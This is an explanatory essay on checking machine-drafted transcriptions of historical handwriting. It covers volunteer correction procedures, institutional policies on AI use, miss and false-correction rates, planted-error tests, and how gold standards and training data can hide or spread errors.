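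Kasperowski and colleagues conclude that knowledge of local history, and even an emotional connection to the people in the records, are central to accurate corrections. The volunteers believed this, and said so with the project leader present. Somebody who knows Gothenburg's streets could plausibly recognise a badly written street name, but they may also misread another street's name as one they know. The study cannot show how often each happens.

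Rereading for sense works best for finding suspicious words, and the volunteer then decides from the image whether to change them. As the medieval court rolls showed, a correction that improves the sense can replace the right word with a wrong one. The Gothenburg volunteer described the job as being true to the shapes of the letters, "not trying to write up some content".

A break might help, because the volunteer forgets what they expected the page to say and reads more of the same handwriting in the meantime, but no experiment seems to have tested this. FromThePage's *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025) notes that people go back and correct their early misreadings once they know the handwriting well.

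Not every website allows this. Volunteers who correct machine transcriptions of naturalists' field journals for the Academy of Natural Sciences in Philadelphia can't save a page and return to it, according to Zooniverse's *FAQ* for the project. Pages also come up in random order, because most volunteers in an early trial disliked working through a journal in sequence. Random order suits people who want variety, but it makes one naturalist's handwriting harder to learn. A project like this has to rely more on its other readers.

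### Marking doubt and asking someone else

The US National Archives asks volunteers to type "[illegible]" for a word they can't make out. FromThePage gives "[unclear: possibly Jones?]" as an example of a more informative note. Practitioners use these conventions because an unmarked guess looks the same as a word the volunteer could read.

General models seldom mark uncertain readings, so volunteers often have to. FromThePage describes an entry in the account books of Jeremiah White Graves that mentions an enslaved man whose name might be "Aubry" or "Caly". Two entries may be the only surviving record of that name. Transcribing only the wrong reading could keep people from finding him, so including both lets them find him under either name.

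Doubt marks help only with words that somebody found doubtful. The main reason for a second reader is to catch plausible errors that the volunteer accepted without noticing.

Projects commonly use second readers. The Smithsonian chose to have volunteers review one another's work instead of using software to match independent versions, according to *Smithsonian Transcription Center*, a profile on the US government's citizen science website. The field journals project usually has about five people look at each page and requires at least three. The evidence for review comes from volunteers checking other volunteers' typing, and even in that setting, review was less accurate than independent typing for some fields.

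Additional readers help most if they miss different errors. The second reader should therefore also look at the image before the transcription, at least for names and numbers, and preferably shouldn't know which words the first reader changed.

### A short passage, checked

Here is an invented entry from an English police book of the 1880s:

> Stolen from a line in Mill Lane on 14 June, two
> flannel peticoats and a shirt marked J.H.

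The machine's draft has two wrong words:

> Stolen from a line in Mill Lane on 14 June, two
> flaunel peticoats and a skirt marked J.H.

A volunteer who reads only the draft will fix "flaunel". They will probably also change "peticoats" to "petticoats", although the clerk did leave out a t. They will miss the misreading "skirt" because it fits with petticoats. The draft will still have two wrong words, one missed and one introduced by the volunteer, and neither will look wrong.

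A volunteer following the procedure covers the draft and reads the second line from the image as "flannel peticoats and a shirt marked", followed by two initials. When they uncover the draft, two words differ from what they read.

"Flaunel" is easy to correct because this clerk's n and u look the same, so the strokes fit "flannel" just as well, and only "flannel" is a word. "Skirt" takes more care because "shirt" is also a word and differs by only one letter. The clerk wrote a clear k in "marked", later in the same line, and the second letter of the word the machine read as "skirt" looks nothing like it, so the volunteer changes the word to "shirt".

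The machine's "Peticoats" matches what the volunteer read, but the volunteer looks again because the spelling is odd. There is only one upright stroke between the e and the i, so the clerk wrote one t and the volunteer keeps the spelling. If the website has tags, the volunteer can add "petticoats" as a tag so that people searching for that spelling can find the page.

The volunteer then checks the date and the initials. The 14 is clear. The J looks like the one in "June", but many writers of the time made I and J almost alike, and the page has no capital I to compare it with. The volunteer therefore types "[unclear: J.H. or I.H.]".

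The volunteer finds nothing new here by rereading for sense, and might be tempted to change "shirt" back to "skirt". Two weeks later, after thirty more reports, the volunteer has seen the clerk write "Isaac" with a capital I that has no tail, and goes back to change the note to "J.H." A second reader then covers the transcription and reads the entry from the image.

Checking letter by letter takes a lot of work, even for two lines about washing. On a long, easy letter, most volunteers will reasonably read each line once against the image and check letter by letter only for names, numbers and anything odd.

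### Training and spelling rules

Keeping "peticoats" was easy only because the volunteer knew the rule on spelling. The National Archives' *Citizen Archivist Dashboard* tells people to type words exactly as written, including misspellings, and to put the correct spelling of a name, place or event in a tag or comment. Without such a rule, one volunteer will restore spellings the machine modernised and the next will modernise them again.

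The rules also need to list their exceptions. The National Archives lets people rejoin a word hyphenated across two lines, changing "per-son" to "person", so that the search engine can find it. A volunteer who didn't know this would change it back on every page. Projects also need to say what to do with abbreviations, crossed-out text and punctuation. Punctuation that the recogniser had added greatly frustrated one of the Gothenburg volunteers.

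Asking volunteers to copy spelling exactly also helps staff notice when someone has transcribed a page in an unusual way. At the Library of Virginia, the volunteer who dictated army records to speech software submitted text with "ensure" where the page had "insure", and with abbreviations written out in full. The library explains that this surprised staff because they ask volunteers to keep the original spelling and abbreviations.

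Training matters more when a machine has already done the easy tasks. Zooniverse warns that giving simple tasks to software can limit who is able to take part, unless the project also offers a way to learn the harder ones. The wills project has a separate "Handwriting Training" task for beginners. The University of Exeter (2024) also points its volunteers to a tutorial and a field guide with sample alphabets, common phrases and transcription rules, which they can open while they work.

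The Gothenburg project sent every newcomer a manual, but the volunteers could already read old handwriting and mostly preferred to start correcting straight away. They valued the manual for its list of dictionaries and census databases. Because most of the reported thefts were of clothes and cloth, one volunteer wrote a glossary of textiles. It grew to describe more than 100 historical terms, and the project added it to the manual. A volunteer can use the glossary to check whether an unlikely word in the draft is a real fabric before changing it.

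### Why people volunteer, and whether they want a draft

The Gothenburg volunteers were curious about the software they were training, but they mainly wanted to learn about the people in the reports. "You sometimes feel that you know specific bicycle thieves," one said. All seven were retired and experienced in archival research, so their views can't be generalized to students or casual visitors. They also enjoyed different things about the work. A former judge found the legal language easy and took part for the challenge of deciphering difficult handwriting, which a good machine draft removes.

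A project should therefore let volunteers work without the draft where it can. On the field journals project, they can delete the machine's text and type the page themselves, and a reset button restores the text. The wills project offered checking and transcribing as separate tasks. Between 15 October and 7 November 2024, people checked 103,721 lines and transcribed 19,104 from scratch, according to Zooniverse (2024). They checked more than five times as many lines as they transcribed, but the gap in hours was probably smaller because people can check several lines in the time it takes to transcribe one.

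The US Library of Congress goes further and discourages volunteers from using AI on handwriting at all. Its policy, *Can volunteers use AI to create transcriptions?* (last updated in July 2026), gives two reasons.

The library has found that AI is usually worse than people at transcribing, especially historical handwriting, and that its errors are hard to spot because it fills gaps with plausible words. It says that volunteers who use AI because they can't read the original probably can't check the result either, so they shouldn't submit it.

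The second is what volunteers get out of the work. The library considers public engagement as important as the text in By the People, its transcription programme. "We aren't interested in trying to produce as much text as possible," it writes in its policy. It wants people to read closely and learn to decipher old documents, partly because they need that skill to review other people's transcriptions.

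The Academy of Natural Sciences says that some of its journals are especially hard to read, and that a few words from a machine draft often let people work out the rest of a sentence. Drafts also make the job less intimidating. FromThePage reports that the volunteer who transcribed Graves's diaries was too daunted to start on his account books, where the enslaved man's name appears. The post's writer had also been putting them off, and then used a Gemini draft on them.

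Typing the pages by hand also takes a long time. Five people typed the first 800 or so Gothenburg pages in three months, and at that pace the whole collection would have taken them nearly eight years. The wills project has had more than 2,500 volunteers, according to *How to run a volunteer transcription project* (Prokop, 2026), a guide from the company behind Transkribus. One of the project's researchers told the company that the work wouldn't have been possible without the software.

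The library's general claim about accuracy is out of date for clear English handwriting, where the best models now get only a few words in a hundred wrong. In the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription*, a staff member judged that Gemini 3's transcription of a document was probably better than their own would have been, though they caught a mistake in the first line of a table. The library's claim often still holds for more difficult handwriting and other languages.

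The library and Prokop disagree more sharply over who can check a draft. The library thinks people who can't transcribe a page can't check it. Prokop thinks somebody who could never read a seventeenth-century hand alone can still spot a wrong letter in a draft. Each is right about different errors. A beginner can see that the page has a tall letter where the draft has a short one, but deciding between "shirt" and "skirt" takes some knowledge of how the writer formed an h. In the experiments described earlier, weaker transcribers gained most from a machine's help, while inexperienced radiologists were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions. A beginner with a draft will probably produce a better page than they would alone, but miss most of the draft's plausible errors.

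The library's second reason would still apply if the software improved. If a project is meant to teach people to read old documents, even a perfect draft might defeat that purpose. Prokop says that many volunteers learn the script by correcting, and one Gothenburg volunteer felt they had also learned from the machine's reading of very difficult pages. Nobody seems to have measured whether people learn as much by correcting as by transcribing. There is good reason to use drafts when the main aim is searchable text, but projects meant mainly to teach reading should be more careful with them.

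### Text from an outside chatbot

Whatever a project decides, volunteers can put a page image into ChatGPT or Gemini and paste in the result. Zooniverse says volunteers shouldn't use outside generative AI unless a project explicitly allows it, because researchers come to the platform for human input. The Library of Congress doesn't prohibit pasted AI text, but tells people to check it thoroughly before submitting it.

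FromThePage objects to volunteers copying and pasting machine text page by page, partly because it wastes effort. An archive that wants machine text can have a program process the whole collection. The more serious objection is that the archivist believes a person has read the page, and text from a general model is very hard to spot-check.

Staff can't reliably detect machine use by reading the finished text. The conscientious volunteer described earlier typed every letter herself, but her odd transcriptions made her institution suspect a machine. Modernised spellings and expanded abbreviations are better clues, but staff have to compare the text with the image to find them, and a well-meaning volunteer can introduce them too.

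Asking volunteers what they did is probably more useful. A project could add a box to tick if they started from a machine transcription, and a space to name the software. Volunteers are more likely to be honest if ticking the box sends the page for an extra check instead of getting them into trouble.

Offering an official tool can also help. Some By the People volunteers told the Library of Congress that they were running typed and printed pages through outside text recognition software and pasting in the results. Algee (2025) explains in *Volunteers Leverage OCR to Transcribe Library of Congress Digital Collections* that the library responded in July 2023 by adding its own text recognition button, which let it set limits on use. It later restricted the button to registered users because anonymous users were more likely to submit the machine's text unedited or use the button on unsuitable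 pages. Staff can also turn the button off for collections that are mostly handwritten.

On a campaign of mainly typed letters, pages where volunteers used the button took an average of 1.38 saves, submissions and edits, compared with 2.68 for the campaign as a whole. Algee is cautious about calling the tool more efficient. Volunteers probably chose it for the clearest pages, and a page also gets few edits when nobody corrects it.

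### Recording what the machine did

Readers need to know which text a machine produced, because they should look for different errors in it. The field journals project handles this well. Its transcriptions go to the Biodiversity Heritage Library, an online collection, with a notice of whether people, machines or both created them. Readers can report mistakes, and the project openly accepts that its final versions will still contain some.

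About a third of Zooniverse's active projects use machine learning. After volunteers asked for more transparency, Zooniverse wrote a framework that requires projects to say on their home page whether they use AI, explain how and why on another page, and distinguish the tasks that involve it from those that don't.

A label that is too short can mislead people. The Library of Congress used to mark pages with "This transcription was started with OCR", and the notice stayed on after volunteers had corrected the text. In user tests, some people thought the software had produced the corrected text, and so believed the software was much more accurate than it was. The library removed the notice, which fixed that problem but also took away information that a researcher might want. A notice saying that software drafted the page and two volunteers corrected it, with a link to the original draft, would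 have avoided both problems.

On FromThePage, volunteers delete the warning on a machine draft once they have reviewed the text, but a robot icon stays beside the machine draft in the page's history. Someone who downloads only the text won't see the icon, so a project should also note in its exported files that the text began as a machine draft.

There is no agreed format for recording the use of automatic transcription tools. Ridge (2026), in *Documenting AI-created/enhanced records in catalogues/metadata/displays?*, asked colleagues in libraries and museums whether they knew of a standard, and the one who replied on the mailing list did not. Some libraries publish error rates, and others store the software's name, version and processing date with the text. Ridge points out that recording the version also shows which pages would benefit most from being run through newer software.

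Until there is a standard, a project can record the software, its version and the date with each page, along with the machine's unedited draft, whether the volunteer started from that draft, and how many people checked the result. The unedited draft matters most, because without it nobody can later tell whether the error "skirt" was the machine's or the volunteer's.

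## Measuring how reliable the combined process is

To find out how well its volunteers correct the machine, a project needs three versions of the same pages: the unedited draft, the corrected text and a gold standard. Let e be the machine's word error rate and m the miss rate. Let f be the rate of false corrections, meaning the share of the machine's correct words that the volunteer makes wrong. The residual error is then

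e·m + (1 − e)·f

The first term is the machine's errors that the volunteer left in, and the second is the errors that the volunteer added. Replacing a wrong word with a different wrong word counts as a miss because the text is no better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that volunteers get 2% of words wrong when they work from a blank page. They then correct two drafts, one from older software and one from newer:

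| | Older draft | Newer draft |
|---|---|---|
| Words wrong in the draft (e) | 4% | 1% |
| Miss rate (m) | 50% | 90% |
| False corrections (f) | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Machine errors left in 10,000 words | 200 | 90 |
| Errors added to 10,000 words | 19 | 20 |
| Residual error | 2.2% | 1.1% |

A manager can't decide from the miss rate alone whether to use drafts. The people correcting the newer draft miss nine errors in ten, but their text has half as many wrong words as the corrected older draft and clearly fewer than text transcribed from scratch. The corrected older draft is slightly worse than text transcribed from scratch, even though its reviewers caught half the errors.

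There is a catch, though. The newer draft had 100 errors in 10,000 words before anyone reviewed it, and has 110 afterwards, because the volunteers fixed ten words and spoiled twenty. Review improves a text only if

e(1 − m) > (1 − e)f

For the newer draft, that means catching at least 20 of the 100 errors. If names matter most, the project can calculate all three rates for names alone.

### A trial with drafts and blank pages

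A fair trial could go like this:

1. Write down what counts as an error, including capitals, punctuation and expanded abbreviations.
2. Pick pages at random. Have two people who never see the draft transcribe them independently, and a third settle the differences from the image. This is the gold standard.
3. For each page, choose at random which volunteers get the draft and which get a blank page. Everyone does some of both, but nobody sees the same page twice.
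4. Score the corrected drafts, the blank-page transcriptions and the raw draft against the gold standard.
5. Sort the words by whether the draft had them right and whether the corrected text does. This gives m and f.

The rules have to be set before scoring because many differences, such as capitalization, are matters of style. If the person making the gold standard happens to follow the same style as the machine, the draft group will score better without being more accurate.

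The project should also decide in advance how accurate the text has to be. FromThePage passes on a rough guide from Humphries: a text with 3% of characters wrong is a first draft at best, one with 1% wrong still needs close proofreading, and one with 0.5% wrong is usable and trustworthy. He describes 0.5% as one or two wrong characters a page, but a page of 1,500 characters would have seven or eight. It is safer to look at a few corrected pages and judge whether they are accurate enough.

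Step 3 matters because people who choose their own work don't get equally hard pages. *On Improving Error & Quality in Crowdsourced Transcription* (Bastida, 2022) reproduces a discussion in which John Dougan of the Missouri State Archives said that accuracy scores plummet for volunteers who settle disagreements between two typists, because they get the records that everybody else struggled with.

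The trial should report m and f separately because the same residual error can have different causes. The older draft would also end up with 2.2% of words wrong if volunteers missed only a quarter of the errors but spoiled 1.2% of the correct words. Those volunteers would need clearer rules about what to leave alone, and telling them to look harder for mistakes would be bad advice.

In the same discussion, Ben Brumfield described a British Library project on medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts. When the project was almost finished, a newcomer started changing the old spellings to modern ones, which made every page they touched less faithful to the manuscript. An average for the whole project could easily hide the effect of one such person, so it is worth calculating f for each volunteer who has corrected enough text.

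### Planted errors

Measuring m takes a lot of text when the draft has few errors. If 1% of words are wrong, a project needs a gold standard of 20,000 words to see what volunteers do with 200 errors. It can avoid most of that work by replacing 200 words in the draft with wrong ones and counting how many remain after review. Somebody then has to verify only those 200 words.

Lang and Rio-Ross describe an early attempt in *Using Amazon Mechanical Turk to Transcribe Historical Handwritten Documents* (2011). They paid online workers eight cents a page to transcribe a 72-page diary of the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, and ten cents a page to proofread the transcription. Before the proofreading, they inserted strings such as "vxz" into the middle of words and stray words such as "bark" between them. If the insertions were still there afterwards, they withheld payment and reposted the page. If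 the insertions were gone, they assumed the worker had proofread the page thoroughly.

That assumption is generous, because anybody reading the text would notice "interpvxzolated" and could delete it without opening the image. Brumfield, who knew of no other transcription project using the method in 2012, wrote more cautiously that the worker had at least made a good-faith effort. Lang and Rio-Ross didn't score the finished diary against a gold standard, so we can't tell how many ordinary errors the proofreaders left.

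Planted errors give a useful estimate of the miss rate only if they resemble the machine's own errors. Good examples are "skirt" for "shirt", a surname with the wrong first letter, a date one year out and a missing word. The best models are the errors found in the gold-standard pages. Even realistic planted errors often fall on clear handwriting, where a glance at the image is enough to correct them, while the machine's real errors tend to fall on the worst handwriting. Planted errors therefore mainly measure whether people look at the image. The miss rate for real errors is probably higher, and a few gold-standard pages can show by how much.

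If volunteers miss 60 of 200 planted errors, the estimated miss rate is 30%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points either way, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%. (The 1.96 gives a range that would contain the true rate in 95% of such tests.) With only 50 planted errors, the margin would be about 13 points. Both calculations assume that each miss is independent. If three people reviewed all the pages, the result describes those three people.

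Planting many errors on each page finishes the test sooner but changes what it measures. A 200-word page of the newer draft has about two errors. Planting two more doubles that number, and volunteers who keep finding errors may stay more alert than they would on an ordinary page. Planting one error in every five pages raises the total by only a tenth, but a project would then need 1,000 pages to plant 200 errors.

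#### Telling volunteers, and cleaning up

Volunteers give their time for free, and some will resent being tested without warning. The project should tell them beforehand that some pages contain deliberate errors, without saying which pages, and explain what the errors are for and that staff will remove them. If this notice appears only during a two-week test, volunteers will probably check more carefully in those two weeks. A permanent notice makes that extra care part of the normal process.

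Projects differ on what they tell volunteers about their own results. Missouri doesn't let volunteers see their scores. When somebody keeps making the same mistake, the coordinator sends that person a friendly email written as if it went to everyone. Ina Schäfer, who manages the volunteers on another project in Bastida's webinar, does send such emails to everyone, in case volunteers talk to each other about them. Both approaches are kind, but volunteers can't tell whether the mistake was theirs. FromThePage has discussed showing transcribers how their work compares with a gold standard, so that they learn from the differences. A website could do this with planted errors by showing volunteers the ones they missed as soon as they finish a page, while keeping the totals private.

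The log should record the page, position and correct reading of every planted error, so that staff can go to each place and restore the right word. Searching for the planted words can miss errors. If the project plants "skirt" and a volunteer changes it to "short", a search for "skirt" won't find the word, which is still wrong. Until staff have restored the right words on a page, it shouldn't go into the public search or into training data for another model.

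### How much text to score

Say the residual error is around 2% and the manager wants to know it to within half a percentage point. If errors fell independently, the number of words to score would be

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,000

That is 15 pages of 200 words, which is a pleasantly small job. Unfortunately, errors cluster by page. With independent errors, the error rates of 200-word pages would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. If the real pages have a standard deviation of 2 points, the project needs

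(1.96 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 62 pages

or some 12,400 words. At the 11 minutes a page that Leiva's participants took, two people would spend about 23 hours typing that gold standard, before anyone reconciled their versions. A pilot with 15 or 20 pages will show how much the error rate varies. Scoring a short passage from each of many pages also gives a better estimate than scoring the same number of words from a few whole pages.

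Notes from Nature is a project that transcribes museum specimen labels. Austin Mast, a biologist at Florida State University, told the 2022 webinar that a fault with the project's images once produced 2,820 transcriptions of the same plant label. Volunteers seldom misspelt "sedum" but often misspelt "integrifolium". This was a very good sample of volunteers, but it couldn't give an error rate for the collection because it included only one label.

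Measuring small differences between methods takes far more text. The corrected older draft had 2.2% of words wrong, compared with 2% when volunteers started from a blank page. If error rates vary by 2 points between pages, estimating that gap to within a tenth of a point takes about 3,000 pages in each group. No archive will do that, or needs to, because a gap that small can't matter much. Estimating it to within half a point takes about 120 pages in each group. Using the same pages in both groups reduces the number needed, because some of the variation between pages cancels out.

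The rate of false corrections is the hardest to estimate because they are so rare. At a rate of 0.2%, 3,000 words would contain about six, but a count of six is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to over 0.4%. For the newer draft, a difference that large determines whether the volunteers are improving the text or damaging it.

### Gold standards that hide errors

Having an expert correct the machine's draft is the quickest way to make a gold standard, but it is a poor way to test volunteers who correct the same draft, because the draft may bias the expert too.

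Take the older draft again, with 400 errors in 10,000 words. The expert fixes 300 and misses the 100 that are hardest to spot. The volunteers miss 200, including those same 100. Both groups' scores are now wrong:

| | True figure | Measured against the expert's version |
|---|---|---|
| Words wrong in the draft | 4% | 3% |
| Volunteers' miss rate | 50% | 33% |
| Words wrong after correction | 2.2% | 1.2% |
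| Words wrong from a blank page | 2% | up to 3% |

The blank-page group scores worse than it should because the gold standard is wrong in 100 places, and anyone who reads those words correctly is marked wrong. The trial would appear to show that the draft had cut errors by more than half, when it had slightly increased them.

This mistake is easy to make. FromThePage's error rates have this weakness when the edited text began as the machine's draft. Berzak and colleagues point out that correcting a program's output was the usual way to make gold standards for sentence diagrams, although doing so raised each program's score in their experiment.

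A faulty gold standard can also make software look worse than it is. Jungo, Wegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition*, examined letters to and from Heinrich Bullinger, a sixteenth-century Swiss church reformer. Scholars had already transcribed the pages, and a program had matched the text to more than 150,000 lines of handwriting. When a word ran over the end of a line, the program usually put the whole word on one line and deleted the fragment from the other. People checked 1,900 lines and corrected 1,463. A recogniser had a character error rate of 19.5% when measured against the uncorrected text of those lines and 12.9% against the corrected text, so about a third of its apparent errors were mistakes in the gold standard. These lines were unusually bad (the recogniser had an error rate of 9.1% on the whole test set), but the gold standard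 for the other lines has the same kind of faults.

Some projects try to get a gold standard by keeping only the lines on which two people agree. Tarride, Faine and colleagues (2023), in *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations*, did this with council minutes from the French city of Belfort, which 87 people had helped to transcribe. Their recogniser misread 5.6% of characters on lines where two people had typed identical text. When they retrained and retested it on a random split of the lines, it misread 10.5%.

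People agree most readily on short lines in clear handwriting, so the agreed lines made an easy test. The recogniser's results suggest this too, because it did better on these test lines than on the lines it had learned from, where its error rate was 8.7%. The random lines aren't a reliable test either, because some of their transcriptions are wrong. Tarride and colleagues show four versions of one line about weights and measures, two by people and two by programs, and none is completely right. The true error rate could be anywhere in this range, and only a careful new transcription of randomly chosen lines would find it.

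### Agreement in the American Medical Directory

The largest recent comparison of machine and human transcription has the same difficulty, and handles it openly. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, extracted the 1912 and 1921 editions of a printed register of US doctors, with about 140,000 and 150,000 entries. In 2022 a commercial firm had typed both editions. Two workers entered each record independently and a third person reconciled them. Dahl and colleagues counted how many of the typed records each of five methods found:

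| Method | 1912 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|
| A script that sorts commercial text recognition output into fields | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, using that output and the page image | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| An open-weight language model, using that output | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| The same model with open-source text recognition | 93.6% | 92.7% |
| The script and Gemini combined | 97.8% | 98.3% |

AI coding agents wrote the script's rules. The table is weak evidence of how well current models read handwritten letters and diaries, because the pages are printed and Google has since withdrawn that version of Gemini. The typing cost €14.70 a page, or almost €33,000 for 2,242 pages, while the commercial text recognition and Gemini together cost about €0.03 a page, or €75 in all. The €75 excludes the time people spent building and checking the system, which would account for most of the cost in a project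 that reviews its results.

Dahl and colleagues insist that their percentages measure agreement, because nobody knows how many errors the typists made. If the machine is wrong with probability e_m and the typed data with probability e_r, and they err independently and never in the same way, they agree with probability

(1 − e_m)(1 − e_r)

If the typists and the machine agree on 98% of entries, the typists could be perfect and the machine wrong on 2%, or the typists could be wrong on 1.5% and the machine on only 0.5%. The formula fails if the two sometimes make the same mistake. For example, if they agree on 98% of entries but 1% of all entries are wrong in the same way in both, the machine's error rate could be as high as 3%.

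Some of the disagreements clearly came from the typed data. The typists worked from poorer scans than the machines did. In the 1912 edition they marked 2,271 entries as uncertain, and about half of those had a question mark in the name. The scoring matched records by name, so no machine could match the entries with question marks in their names. Those entries account for roughly 1,100 of the 2,716 records that the combined method supposedly missed.

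The typists also left entries out. On the 197 pages of the 1921 edition that they hadn't fully transcribed, only 88% of the combined method's records matched a typed one, compared with 98% on complete pages. Many of the unmatched records were for doctors the typists had skipped. Dahl and colleagues excluded those pages from their main results, which was possible only because the typists had noted the gaps.

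A transcription process can also look more accurate than it is when it is tested on the same data used to adjust it. Dahl and colleagues' combined method initially found the right county for 91% of the 1921 entries. A cleaning rule raised this to 97%, but they had chosen the rule by comparing its results with the same typed data, so some of the gain may come from copying the typists' habits. They did check the script for this problem, and leaving out the pages used to develop it changed the results by at most 0.23 points. A project that adjusts its instructions to volunteers after seeing the scores should likewise test the new instructions on new pages.

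Dahl and colleagues plan to use the page images to settle disagreements between the machine and the typists, and to verify a separate sample. They need the sample because checking only the disagreements would miss any entry that the machine and the typists got wrong in the same way.

### What Transcribe Bentham measured

The best-known figures for volunteers transcribing from images without any machine text come from Transcribe Bentham. *‘Making such bargain’* (Causer, Grint and colleagues, 2018) analysed 4,364 transcripts that the project's staff checked between October 2012 and June 2014. Staff made 13,279 alterations to the volunteers' 1,180,829 words, about one for every 89 words, or 1.1%. They left the wording of 46% of the transcripts unchanged and made ten or more changes in 8%.

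This is impressive for handwriting as bad as Bentham's, but not all the mistakes were harmless. In one 111-word note, staff changed "respects" to "reports" and "Brumbury" to "Bunbury", which shows that people working alone make plausible errors too.

The true error rate was probably above 1.1%, because staff started from the volunteer's text and could miss errors, as any reviewer can. If staff missed 30% of the errors, volunteers got about 1.6% of words wrong, and if they missed 44%, volunteers got 2% wrong, the same as the invented blank-page rate above. Causer and colleagues call the checking an "unavoidably impressionistic and subjective judgement", and staff aimed for a reliable text rather than a perfect one.

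Staff took an average of 207 seconds to check a transcript of about 271 words, or about three quarters of a second per word. That included correcting the codes that volunteers add to mark deletions and insertions. Even for an experienced editor who reads Bentham's handwriting quickly, this pace leaves little time to compare every word with the image.

The average checking time fell from 364 seconds to 141 after the project improved its website in July 2013, but the volunteers' accuracy did not improve by as much. Changes to the wording fell only from about four per transcript to three. Most of the saving came from the codes, which needed half as many corrections, and the transcripts were also shorter. Checking time could be a similarly misleading measure of the quality of machine drafts.

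Archives accept imperfect checking because it costs much less than having an expert transcribe each page. Causer and colleagues estimated that a senior researcher would need 45 minutes to transcribe a page, at a cost of £18.35, while paying the same person to check a volunteer's version cost £0.97. For the 61,110 pages that remained in 2014, checking would cost about £59,000 and expert transcription £1.12 million, although funders had already put £589,000 into the project, including photography and software.

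FromThePage has since built this kind of measurement into its platform. As Brumfield explained in the 2022 webinar, it shows staff a random selection of pages, perhaps 500 out of 10,000, and hides the volunteers' names. It then counts how many characters staff change before they approve each page, and totals the changes by volunteer and by document. This takes little work and helps staff find the volunteers and the handwriting that need attention. But the count includes only the errors that staff notice, so a hurried reviewer makes volunteers look more accurate than they are. When volunteers start from a machine draft, staff may also miss the same plausible errors that the volunteers missed. Planting a few errors in the pages before staff review them would show how much to trust the count.

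### Errors that train the next model

Errors that survive review can spread when someone reuses the text. Missouri's archivists first indexed the state's death certificates from an older printed index. They didn't know that about 10% of it was wrong, and their own single round of typing added another 4% to 5%, according to an account published by FromThePage.

Machine learning makes this kind of reuse routine. Volunteers correct a draft, and the project trains its next recogniser on the corrected pages. Half of the machine's errors in the older draft survive correction, so 2% of the words in the training text repeat the old model's misreadings, and the new model learns them as correct.

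Scattered errors probably do little harm, because the training data also contains correct readings of the same letters. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the old model always turned "Mooss" into "Moose" and volunteers seldom changed it back, the new model will learn to modernise the name too, and volunteers will probably miss the error again. If the project tests the new model on other pages from the same corrected collection, "Moose" will count as right. The measured error rate can therefore fall with each round of training while some errors become permanent.

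Jungo and colleagues found that their recognisers for the Bullinger letters often completed words that the writer had broken off at the end of a line, because the training text contained hardly any parts of words. Removing suspect lines from the training data mostly didn't help. One recogniser scored 12.9% after training on all the data and between 13.0% and 13.4% after training on the filtered sets. Repairing the lines automatically is also difficult. In *CTC Transcription Alignment of the Bullinger Letters* (2025), the best method matched 86% of lines correctly in one group of hand-corrected pages and 80% in another.

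Tarride and colleagues had a similar experience in Belfort. When they trained only on the roughly 30% of lines with the highest agreement, the character error rate rose from 5.0% to 8.5%. This discarded most of their examples, including the hardest handwriting. Adding machine transcriptions to the training data helped. Their lowest error rate, 4.3%, came from using every human, machine and merged version of each line. They tested on easy lines on which people agreed, so the result may make the method look better than it is, but it suggests that projects needn't exclude machine-derived text from training.

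It does need to keep such text out of the test. *Humans in the loop* (Guralnick, LaFrance and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that separated the two. The team trained software to find and classify the labels on photographs of dried plants, and early versions succeeded about 75% of the time. After 177 volunteers marked which of the software's answers were wrong, the team retrained it on the corrections. On 923 randomly chosen sheets, the new version found and classified the main label correctly 93.9% of the time. Two of the researchers judged this while looking at the software's answers, so they may have been a little lenient. For the separate task of reading the labels, volunteers produced an independent gold standard, which the team used to choose among 510 versions of the software.

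An archive can do the same by setting aside a random sample of pages before it trains any model. It has people transcribe these pages without seeing a machine draft, and keeps the pages out of the training data. It can then test each new model and each new group of volunteers on the same pages, as long as nobody publishes the transcriptions where a general-purpose model might learn them.
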